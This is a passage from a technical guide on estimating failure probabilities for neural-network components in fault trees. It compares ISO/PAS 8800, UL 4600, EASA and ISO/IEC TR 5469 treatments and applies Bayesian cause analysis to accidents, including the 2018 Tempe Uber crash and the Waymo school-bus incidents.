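Fussell–Vesely importance shows where an improvement would help most, which here is snow. The value of a better estimate can be judged by multiplying the Birnbaum importance by how far the probability could plausibly move. The snow estimate of 0.2 comes from ten failures in 50 approaches and has a 95% upper limit of 0.32. Moving to that limit would add 0.00024 to the top event probability, or about half its current value. For clear daylight, the upper limit is 0.0047, and moving to it would raise the top event probability by less than 1%. Another thousand approaches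 in clear daylight would therefore do little to reduce the uncertainty in the top event, although 85% of operations take place in those conditions.

The hardware has a low Fussell–Vesely importance but the highest Birnbaum importance in the table. If its failure probability were wrong by a factor of 50, as the pressure transmitter's certificate was, the probability of the top event would rise by about 40%. It can therefore be worth checking a doubtful hardware figure before the network's.

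Whether more snow tests are useful also depends on the allowed probability of the top event. If it is 0.001, the design passes even at the upper limit of the snow estimate, so more testing wouldn't change the decision. If it is 0.0006, the design passes at the point value but fails at the upper limit, so more snow tests are worth running. More precision may also matter little when another component contributes most of the top event's probability. In the simulations of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), accidents depended mostly on failures of the driving policy (the software that decides how the car responds). The other parameters, including those for perception, had limited impact, partly because the simulations assumed that perception rarely fails.

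Importance rankings can change once the model includes dependence between basic events. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree for two redundant sensors with a causal Bayesian network. The network is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and it doesn't require basic events to be independent. Occlusion of the object ranked third of four conditions by Birnbaum importance in the fault tree, but it ranked first in the Bayesian network, where heavy traffic and object size affect how often objects are hidden.

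They also show how a correlation can lead to a harmful fix. In their example, detection is better in bright scenes, but mainly because of the weather. Brightening the camera images raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. The data are illustrative, but a safety engineer could easily make the same mistake with real data.

### Leaving the event without a number

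Before estimating the network's failure probability, the analyst can set it to 0 and then to 1 and calculate the top event's probability each time. If the top event meets its limit even at 1, no estimate is necessary, and if it exceeds the limit even at 0, no estimate will bring it within the limit. For the network in snow, the top event's probability is 0.00009 at 0 and 0.0021 at 1, so an estimate matters only for limits between those two values.

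The analyst can also work backward from the limit on the top event to the highest failure probability the network may have. If the limit is 0.0002, the network may fail on at most 5.7% of snowy approaches. This gives the developers a target and the testers a claim to check, and it doesn't require knowing the network's current failure probability.

Some events should be left without a probability, such as an attack on the camera or a condition that nobody has recorded. An invented value such as 0.001 would hide both epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and ontological uncertainty, which concerns things the model leaves out. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) notes that fault trees have difficulty representing both kinds.

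The structure of the tree still shows which other events, if any, have to coincide with the network's failure, and which conditions affect several branches. For an attack on the camera, it may show that both channels receive the same video, in which case the remedy is a second source of information.

An unwelcome result isn't a good reason to leave the estimate out of the fault tree. According to NASA's handbook, an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from further quantitative analysis. It relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

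If an event has no probability estimate, the software must not treat the missing value as zero when it calculates the top-event probability. The analyst should mark the event "not quantified" and state that the top-event probability covers only the other events. If the unquantified event is a minimal cut set by itself, the calculated probability is a lower bound and can't show that the system meets its limit.

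## Meeting ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and EASA guidance

A failure probability also has to satisfy the documents that a product's assessors use. For cars, the main ones on machine learning are ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. For aircraft in Europe, EASA has published guidance and proposed rules. These documents differ in how they classify a network's errors and in what they require developers to do with the failure probability, and none sets a single failure rate that every neural network must meet.

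### Output insufficiencies in ISO/PAS 8800

Two older standards cover car electronics. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken chip or a programming mistake, and ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. An example is a camera system that can't make out a pedestrian in glare. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. ISO states that it covers risks from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

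A car's sign detector could miss a sign for any of three reasons. A memory chip could degrade and corrupt a weight, which is a random hardware error. A programmer could swap two colour channels in the pre-processing, which is a systematic error. Or the hardware and software could work as designed and the network could still miss a sign under snow, which is an output insufficiency. An analyst who follows this division should give each cause its own basic event, because a miss rate measured on recorded images contains almost no information about degrading chips.

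Braband and Schäbe would count a neural network's errors toward the limit for random failures. ISO/PAS 8800 puts those errors in a separate category. The hardware limits in ISO 26262 therefore don't determine how many errors are acceptable, and the developer needs another target.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't supply a failure probability for neural network components. ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards, and explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Developers instead write an assurance argument for each project, a structured, evidence-backed case that the AI system is safe enough. One clause of the specification covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and an annex lists typical performance metrics. A failure probability can therefore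 be evidence in the argument, but it doesn't replace it.

The target has to be set before work on the network begins. *What's Really Different with AI* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already analysed the vehicle's safety and written system-level requirements. The target may still change later. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, and describes adjusting the requirements if the model can't meet them. Such an adjustment is legitimate only if the rest of the vehicle takes over the risk, since otherwise the developer has only made the requirements easier to meet.

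Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, think that, for highly automated cars, nobody has set the component error rates that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes are already in place. Their framework supported the approval of a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. With a driver supervising, a lane-keeping system might be allowed one failure every 1,000 hours, which a road test can check. Without a supervising driver, the acceptable rate for the whole car is too low to test directly, so engineers have to divide it among the components. ISO 21448 suggests doing this but is vague about how.

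They also object that ISO 26262 expects developers to fix every error they find. No perception system can detect every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre, however long its developers work on it. The framework therefore estimates failure probabilities for the components and combines them in simulation. It is one of the few published methods that have used such probabilities in an approved product.

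### BSI's stop-sign example

The British standards body BSI has published a worked example that shows how a target gets from the vehicle to the network. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, without giving a value. Dividing by the number of stop signs a car meets in that distance gives a permissible miss probability per sign. From the frame rate, the braking distance and the way the car's software combines detections, the engineers then derive requirements for the network:

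| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicle | A permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Network, missed signs | Detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| Network, false detections | No false detection in more than 99% of frames without a sign |
| Network, position | Place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |

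Converting a per-sign requirement into a per-frame one has the same weakness as Pai's per-image limit. A detector that misses every frame of one sign in 20 still meets the 95% requirement. If the car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, that detector misses five of them completely.

The false-detection requirement is also loose by itself. At ten frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames is one every ten seconds on average. The tracking software has to filter these out, so its performance is part of the basic event.

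The last step in the table loses more information. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall. Hawkins chose it because one score can combine missed signs, false detections and position errors. But a detector that finds 90% of stop signs, never finds the rest and makes no false detections scores 0.90. It passes the model requirement but fails the 95% requirement that the score is supposed to represent. Hawkins says that developers must justify the threshold against all three network requirements, but explains how to do so only for the position error. An analyst should ask for the number of missed signs instead of the composite score, which is for the people who train the model.

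Other parts of the example are better models to follow. People outside the development team create the verification data and add extra images of extreme conditions, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. Adding these images is a good way to find weaknesses, but the analyst has to re-weight the results before estimating a failure probability from them. In the fog test, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. To use this result in the fault tree, somebody still has to find out how often real fog is thicker than that.

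ISO/PAS 8800 helps with this, because one of the mandatory requirements Hawkins lists is to tell the vehicle's engineers about any part of the input space where the AI system doesn't meet its safety requirements. For a fault tree, that report should give conditional probabilities. None of the listed requirements specifies a sample size or a confidence level.

ISO marked the 2024 specification for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned an earlier plan for a two-part version of it. In October 2026 the committee registered two parts of a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Their scope refers only to "AI errors", where the 2024 text names three kinds, so the new standard may not keep that classification in its present form. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road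 vehicle AI safety*, an ISO technical report in preparation since June 2026, could matter more to anyone estimating a failure probability. ISO began another technical report on the same day, about applying the 2024 specification to particular uses.

### Safety cases and performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires the developer of a self-driving car to write a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An independent assessor has to check it. The standard lists topics that the case must address, including machine learning, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or a pass mark for any test.

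This makes the distinction between random and systematic failures less important. An error matters if it could make a claim in the safety case false, whatever caused it. A developer may claim that a detector misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, but must then defend both the number and the assumptions behind it, such as the independence of the test approaches.

The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim may be false, and the developer has to respond even if nobody has been hurt. The developer chooses the threshold. Suppose a fleet passes 5,000 signs a month and the claim allows one miss in 5,000, or an average of one a month. If four or more misses in a month trigger an alarm, a detector that only just meets the claim would trigger a false alarm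 in 2% of months, while one that had become five times worse would trigger an alarm in 73% of months.

Indicators can also track the assumptions behind a claim, such as the share of approaches in snow.

### From performance metrics to probabilities at EASA

EASA is the most explicit of the three about putting failure probabilities in the safety assessment. Its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It restates the usual position that only hardware fails at random and that engineers don't quantify software reliability, but it makes an exception for machine learning. It says developers should choose performance metrics that yield an empirical probability for each relevant failure mode, and that the estimate must be conservative where the safety assessment is quantitative.

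Pai found it contradictory to accept failure rates for machine-learnt models but not for other software. EASA justifies the difference by the statistical nature of machine learning, which brings new sources of uncertainty. It adds that existing guidance already requires engineers to allow for imprecise failure-rate data for ordinary components without compromising safety. But it concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

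The Concept Paper includes an example procedure. The developers describe the inputs and outputs, list the failure modes, choose metrics and work out how to convert these into failure probabilities. They add a margin for the difference between performance on the development data and performance in use, then calculate how post-processing changes the result. Finally, they look for parts of the ODD where errors are unusually common and derive the safety requirements.

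EASA remarks that post-processing usually improves performance. How much the sign detector's confirmation rule helps depends on how correlated the images are, so developers should measure the improvement over whole approaches to a sign.

EASA suggests estimating the error in use as the in-sample error, measured on the development data, plus a bound on the generalisation gap, which is the amount by which the error in use exceeds the in-sample error. Establishing this bound can take an impractical amount of data. Suppose the detector fails to confirm one sign in 10,000 in development, and the gap must be below 0.00005 to leave some room under the objective of 0.0002. Bounding the gap that tightly with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 600 million held-out approaches at 95% confidence. EASA presents this only as one possible method, so a developer can propose the exact binomial limit instead,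 which needs 14,978 approaches if none fails. EASA also warns that such errors are averages, which the safety assessment should take into account.

Under EASA's guidance, developers have to allow for aleatory uncertainty, the randomness in the data, in the quantitative assessment and address epistemic uncertainty through the development process. This division is awkward for a fault tree because the uncertainty from having too few recordings of snow would count as epistemic, yet the snow estimate was by far the largest source of uncertainty in the top event in the earlier example. Using an upper confidence limit for snow includes at least part of that uncertainty in the quantitative assessment.

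EASA also restricts machine learning by development assurance level, which runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. It will initially accept no machine-learning component that contains items at level A or B, because it has little operating experience with its guidance and lacks ways to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. A missing No Entry alert has minor effects, which normally corresponds to level D, so the sign detector would qualify. The restriction happens to exclude the functions whose failure limits are hardest to test. A failure with major effects, which corresponds to level C, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and demonstrating that takes about 300,000 failure-free hours. The limits for levels B and A are 100 and 10,000 times stricter.

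After approval, the developer has to record operating data and set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold. This requirement is similar to UL 4600's performance indicators, and the same logs could be used for both.

Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, applies this guidance to a system that helps align a helicopter with a runway. The system's neural network predicts a quantity instead of recognising an object, so every output has some error. Dalla Corte counts an output as unacceptable if its error exceeds a threshold, calls the share of such outputs the exceedance rate, and proposes one global requirement, one local requirement and an operational tolerance. A fault tree for an aircraft normally needs a probability of failure per flight hour, but the thesis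 leaves that conversion to future work.

### EASA's proposed rules and the process standard

The Concept Paper isn't law, though EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA is developing binding material. Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) reports that EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, so the paper's treatment of failure probabilities is a reasonable guide to what the final rules will require.

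A second notice is to connect this general framework to the existing rules for aircraft, operations, air traffic management and other fields. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) gave 2026 as the expected date. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as still moving toward domain-specific requirements. EASA's (2026) summary for aviation authorities from the same month lists the first notice and a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper but no second notice, so the second notice was probably still in preparation.

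The joint SAE and EUROCAE process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is also still a draft, with publication planned for the end of 2026. EASA expects such industry standards to specify the ways of showing compliance that its own guidance leaves open. Until they do, an applicant has to agree with EASA on the method for estimating a failure probability before collecting the data.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

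ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies to all industries. It describes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I but not for Class II, where developers can still identify the properties the technology needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III, they can't identify such properties and methods. A separate scale describes how much the safety function depends on the AI. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's general ideas to cars but doesn't use its classes.

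Assigning a component to a class doesn't establish whether statistics can support a safety claim about it, a question Ladkin still considered controversial in 2024. A developer could place a sign detector in Class II, list every property it should have, and still have no agreed way to show that it misses fewer than one sign in 5,000.

The successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications, which can contain requirements, unlike technical reports. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples of application. The committee registered it in May 2024.

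### Working under more than one document

| Document | Failure rate for the network | Treatment of its errors | Main evidence | Left to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Comes from vehicle-level analysis | Output insufficiencies | Assurance argument, independent tests | Target, metric, confidence level |
| UL 4600 | None set | Threats to claims in the safety case | Safety case, performance indicators | Acceptable risk, thresholds |
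| EASA Concept Paper | Depends on the severity of the failure | Failure modes with conservative probabilities | Metrics, error margins, operating data | Metrics, method of estimation |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None set | Risk factors of the technology | No requirements | Nearly everything |

Suppose a supplier sells the same sign-recognition network to a carmaker and an aircraft manufacturer. The carmaker excludes missed signs from its calculation of random hardware failures, while the aircraft manufacturer needs to include them in its quantitative safety assessment. The supplier can satisfy both by reporting hardware failures and network misses separately. Either customer can then add them in a fault tree, because the top event occurs whichever category the cause belongs to. Each customer also needs a miss rate for its own operational profile, since a rate measured on German road signs isn't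 evidence about taxiway signs.

ISO 26262 and EASA's guidance are harder to reconcile on redundancy. ISO 26262 lets developers divide a strict safety requirement between independent elements, each of which then has a lower integrity level. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within a machine-learning component. If developers duplicate a function to improve reliability, EASA tells them to check that the duplicates' errors are uncorrelated.

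An example from Werling and colleagues shows how much depends on that check. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians, and with a uniform prior their expected miss probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss is

$$\frac{1 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 + 2 \times 3}{1{,}002^2} \approx 0.000011$$

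Testing the three sensors as one unit would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so assuming independence reduces the testing by 99%. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in the 1% of encounters with heavy spray, the probability rises to about 0.00026, 24 times as high, even if the sensors are independent within those encounters. Three misses in total are far too few to tell these cases apart. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for dependent performance. A supplier with customers in both industries should test for joint failures from the start, because the aircraft manufacturer will need the result and the carmaker's calculation is unreliable without it.

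Where the supplier can sell also depends on the strictest rule. ISO/PAS 8800 isn't restricted to particular vehicle functions, so it doesn't rule out a network that a car's emergency braking depends on. EASA would for now reject a network in an equally critical role in an aircraft, however good its test record. Successors to ISO/PAS 8800, the Concept Paper and ISO/IEC TR 5469 are being prepared, so contracts and safety cases should name the edition they follow. The raw results should be kept by encounter and condition, so that engineers can recalculate the failure probability if a later edition defines the failure differently.

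## Using the probabilities after an accident

During design, analysts use a fault tree to predict how often the top event will happen. After an accident, investigators use the tree in reverse to work out which minimal cut set caused the top event. The failure probability assigned to the network then affects how strongly they suspect the network rather than the hardware, so a badly chosen value can lead them to investigate the wrong component.

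### Working back to the cause

Let $Q_i$ be the probability of cut set i in the circumstances of the accident, and let $\Pr(E \mid i)$ be the probability of finding the evidence E if cut set i was the cause. If the cut sets are rare enough that two of them hardly ever occur together, Bayes' rule gives the share of cause i as

$$\Pr(i \mid \text{accident}, E) = \frac{Q_i \, \Pr(E \mid i)}{\sum_j Q_j \, \Pr(E \mid j)}$$

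Before there is any evidence, the share is just $Q_i$ divided by the sum of all the $Q_j$.

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in fog. A sensor fault, a braking fault or a missed detection by the network would each be enough to cause this. The investigator has a probability per encounter for each, but the network's probability is pooled over all weather conditions. Suppose also that a test in fog alone would have given a miss probability of 0.05.

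| Cause | Pooled figure | Share | Figure for fog | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor fault | 0.00001 | 3% | 0.00001 | 0.02% |
| Braking fault | 0.0002 | 65% | 0.0002 | 0.4% |
| Missed detection | 0.0001 | 32% | 0.05 | 99.6% |

An investigator using the pooled figure would start by taking the brakes apart, although the network is almost certainly the cause given the figure for fog.

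Suppose that 1,000 of every million encounters happen in fog. The network misses 50 pedestrians in those and another 50 in the other 999,000, for a pooled figure of 100 in a million. The hardware fails 210 times in all, but only about 0.2 of those failures coincide with fog. The network's share of all failures to brake is therefore 32%, which might interest an insurer. But that figure is wrong for any particular accident, because the network's share is 99.6% in fog and 19% in other weather.

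The calculation assumes that fog doesn't affect the hardware. If moisture made sensor faults 100 times as common, the network's share in fog would still be 98%. Herd and colleagues found that with real detectors, too, a single pooled figure can hide weaknesses in particular conditions.

Good evidence can make up for a poor starting figure. Suppose the investigator has only the pooled figures, but the brake controller's log contains no request to brake. After a braking fault, the log would contain a request unless the controller failed to record it, which has perhaps a 1% chance of happening. After a sensor fault or a missed detection, there would be no request. The missing request therefore raises the network's share from 32% to 89%. If the sensor also passes a self-test that 95% of faulty sensors would fail, the share rises to 98%, close to the answer that the fog test would have given.

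### Entries that distort the result

Using the pooled figure is only one way to get the network's entry wrong. For the accident in fog, the results are:

| Entry for the network | Value | Network's share | Sign in an accident report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate in fog, version in the car | 0.05 | 99.6% | Version and conditions both match the accident |
| Pooled rate | 0.0001 | 32% | Fog is in the narrative but not in the calculation |
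| "Software does not fail" | 0 | 0% | A hardware cause without a physical finding |
| "It failed, so it is certain" | 1 | 99.98% | The accident is the only evidence of the miss |
| Rate in fog, later version | 0.0005 | 70% | The tested version is newer, or has no number |

Zero is the worst of these entries for a neural network because no evidence can correct it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the probability of the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero. If the calculation gives the braking system a 95% probability of being the cause and mechanics find nothing wrong with it, the investigator has to write "undetermined" or blame the driver.

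Entering a failure probability of 1 is circular, since the investigator assumes what the calculation is supposed to establish. The result of 99.98% happens to be nearly right in fog, but the calculation would give the same figure in clear weather, where the correct share is 19%. If somebody copies the value into the design tree, the tree will predict a failure to brake at every encounter.

Developers often retrain the network after an accident, and because the new version is the one they have running, they can easily use its failure rate by mistake. In the table, the new version misses one pedestrian in 2,000 in fog. Using that rate for the old network makes it seem less likely to have caused the accident, and the error is larger the more the retraining improved the network.

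An investigator can also draw a bad conclusion from a correct number. A frozen network that missed a pedestrian will do so again whenever it receives the same images, and probably when it receives similar ones. Suppose the pooled rate of 1 in 10,000 was within its limit. The low rate means only that such images are uncommon in use. The developers may still be able to find out what the images have in common and fix the failure, so it would be a mistake to recommend nothing on the grounds that the accident was bad luck that the safety case allowed for. An accident report with this mistake typically cites a low overall rate as the reason for taking no action, and contains no test of whether the failure repeats.

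### Recovering and replaying the failure

Before calculating any shares, investigators should try to reproduce the failure. They need the exact version of the network, the pre-processing and the decision rules, and the inputs as the network received them. Video from a separate dashboard camera isn't a substitute for those inputs. Continuous recording is feasible for a fleet. Salako and Muhammad cite a US government trial of connected vehicles that recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second, with synchronised video that analysts reviewed.

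Investigators need to replay the recorded input only once if the network is deterministic. If the network misses the pedestrian again and its outputs match the logged ones, it always fails on that input, and the pooled rate no longer matters for this accident. The investigator should still look at the images, because a network that received black frames from a broken camera will miss the pedestrian again when those frames are replayed. If the network detects the pedestrian in the replay, the network as designed handles this input, and something else was different during the accident. The computer may have dropped frames or corrupted a stored weight, or the recording may differ from what the network received.

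A model that samples its output needs to be replayed many times, under the same settings and a realistic server load. If it fails in 30 of 1,000 runs, its failure probability on that input is about 0.03. If this model replaced the network in the fog example, it would get 99.3% of the blame. If it never fails in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is still 0.003, which would give it 93% of the blame. A thousand replays without a failure therefore don't rule out the model as the cause when the alternatives are as rare as hardware faults. The output logged at the time of the accident is better evidence than any number of replays, because it shows whether the model gave the wrong answer.

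The investigators should then test similar inputs, changing the density of the fog, the distance, the pedestrian's clothing and the angle of approach. If the network misses the pedestrian in three of 200 variants, the accident may have come from an isolated weakness, but if it misses in 180, it is unreliable across a whole range of conditions. Neither count can be used as a failure rate in the fault tree, because the investigators deliberately chose variants close to a known failure.

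After an accident in fog, the analyst can revise the fault tree. If the tree had one event for the network in all weather, the analyst can add a separate branch for fog and estimate its probability by testing the network on new encounters drawn at random from foggy operation. The accident stays in the operating record as one failure among all the fleet's foggy encounters. It shouldn't also count in the new test, because it is the reason for running that test. The recording of the accident is useful for checking every later version of the network, although a version trained on it will probably pass whether or not it handles fog in general.

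### Nuclear rules for past events

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) has detailed rules for setting event probabilities when the agency's analysts study something that has gone wrong at a power plant. It draws on more than 900 analyses of events that could have led to an accident, going back to 1969.

Analysts set the basic event for an observed failure to TRUE, meaning it certainly happened. Equipment that worked keeps its ordinary failure probability rather than zero, because it could have failed. The NRC calls this the failure memory approach. The result is the probability that the incident would have damaged the reactor core, given the observed failures.

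NRC analysts enter TRUE for a failure that somebody has observed, because they want to know how close the plant came to an accident. This differs from the mistake of entering a probability of one because the software failed. An investigator who is still trying to find out whether the network failed can't start by assuming it did. Once logs or a replay have established the miss, TRUE is the right entry, and the rest of the tree shows what else could have followed.

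An observed failure also raises the probability of related ones. In the handbook's example, a plant has three emergency diesel generators, and the probability that a shared cause contributes to losing all three is about 0.0001. After one generator has failed, the probability of losing the other two through shared causes is 0.0039, 37 times as high. Successful tests of the other two don't lower this probability. A shared cause is unlikely even after one failure, so the other generators will probably pass, and giving credit for the tests would hide the small chance that the problem spreads. The increase is much larger for copies of one frozen network, because if one copy fails on an input, every copy does. A second channel that runs the same network on the same images therefore adds no protection.

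If a failure doesn't recur when engineers repeat the test and nobody can find the cause, NRC analysts assume it was recoverable and lasted for a suitable period, such as the interval between two routine tests. They also search for similar cases at other plants, because failures that appear isolated may form a pattern. If the failure occurred during a real demand, they set the event to TRUE even though it can't be reproduced. The same treatment seems right for a language model when the log contains a wrong answer that doesn't recur on replay.

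The handbook also requires analysts to estimate how long a weakness was present. If the weakness probably dates from the last time the component worked, they count the whole interval since then. If a gradual process such as corrosion could have caused the failure at any time in that interval, they count half of it. A network's weakness in fog is present from the day that version of the network is released, so the exposure is every foggy trip since then, not just the few seconds before the collision.

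NRC analysts don't use the event under study to make a Bayesian update to their estimate of how often such events start. The handbook gives two reasons. An update would estimate a long-run frequency, not the seriousness of this event. It would also assume that the earlier estimate and the new data describe the same situation, which is doubtful when a specific failure caused the event. Investigators of a neural network failure can similarly set the miss to TRUE in the accident analysis and use all the encounters to revise the estimate in the design tree.

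### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with a driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had Uber play back the recorded sensor data. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system's view of the woman kept changing:

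| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
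| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also had no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. When it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it withheld braking for one second, a delay that Uber had introduced to prevent violent braking at false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard for a collision it could no longer avoid. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

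The event that occurred in this accident was "no correct prediction of the pedestrian's path in time to brake", which depends on both the classifier and the rule for discarding positions. A basic event called "missed detection" did not occur, because the system tracked the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds. Replaying the classifier alone would have shown unstable labels but not why they were fatal. This is a good reason to define the component broadly, as Pai does by including the confirmation rule with the sign detector.

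Most of the retrospective tree needs no probabilities. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the investigators ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor. Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down from six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. An analyst predicting the risk of that trip would have needed a figure like 0.34 for "operator not watching", but after the crash the event is known to have happened. Dashboard video can be a poor substitute for direct evidence of visibility. The woman who was hit appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators at the site found that people could see much better than the recording suggests.

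Percentages of blame aren't much use here either. Bayes' rule divides probability among alternative cut sets, any of which could have produced the accident. In Tempe the evidence points to a single cut set, in which the software didn't predict the pedestrian's path, the operator didn't intervene, and Uber's system had turned off Volvo's emergency braking. These events are inputs to an AND gate, and each has a probability of one. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. That ranking is a judgement about the events in the cut set, and it would have been the same whatever failure rate the software had been assigned.

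To find out which events contributed to the crash, investigators have to ask what would have happened without them. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. Volvo simulated its emergency braking under conditions close to those of the crash, with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, which strongly suggests that deactivating the system mattered. But 17 out of 20 can't be treated as an 85% success rate, because Volvo chose the variations and assumed ideal sensors, a straight path and a constant walking speed.

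The one-second delay probably mattered less than the four seconds in which the software had detected her but not predicted her path. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had braked at once within that limit.

Uber also ran the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, which classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes deal with this crash, but it doesn't show how often the March version failed. It is also weak evidence about other crossings, because the developers knew about the crash when they made the changes.

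Operators of Uber's test cars told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The rules that failed in the crash applied to all of those people, and the operator, the timing or the pedestrian presumably prevented harm in the usual case. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but an analyst who described the crash as one death in 50,000 trips and called it bad luck would have missed causes that were specific enough to fix. Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the delay, and left Volvo's braking switched on.

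### Waymo cars and school buses

Investigators have a series of similar incidents to explain with Waymo's driverless cars, some of them after a repair, rather than a single crash as in Tempe. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an evaluation in October 2025 after media coverage of a Waymo car in Atlanta that failed to remain stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Texas officials counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses between the start of the school year and Waymo's recall in December, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall covered the software of 3,067 cars.

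Bad luck is a poor explanation for Waymo's cars in Texas passing 19 stopped buses in a few months. If a car passed only one in every 100,000 stopped buses it met, the cars would have had to meet about 1.9 million of them in that time. Either the rate was much higher, or it was far higher in some kinds of encounter than in the rest.

A later case shows why a single event called "software failure" would be misleading. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading children. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

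The cut set for this incident therefore has at least two members, because the software's confidence was too low to keep the car stopped without human input and the human assistant gave the wrong answer. The video and the record of the exchange establish both without any probability, but they don't show why the software needed help, why the assistant gave that answer, or whether the other incidents happened in the same way. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause. To replay the incident, investigators would have to run the car's software on the recorded inputs and also show the same images to many assistants, whose answers vary as much as the outputs of a model that samples. If 5% of them answered "No", retraining the bus detector would leave part of the problem in place.

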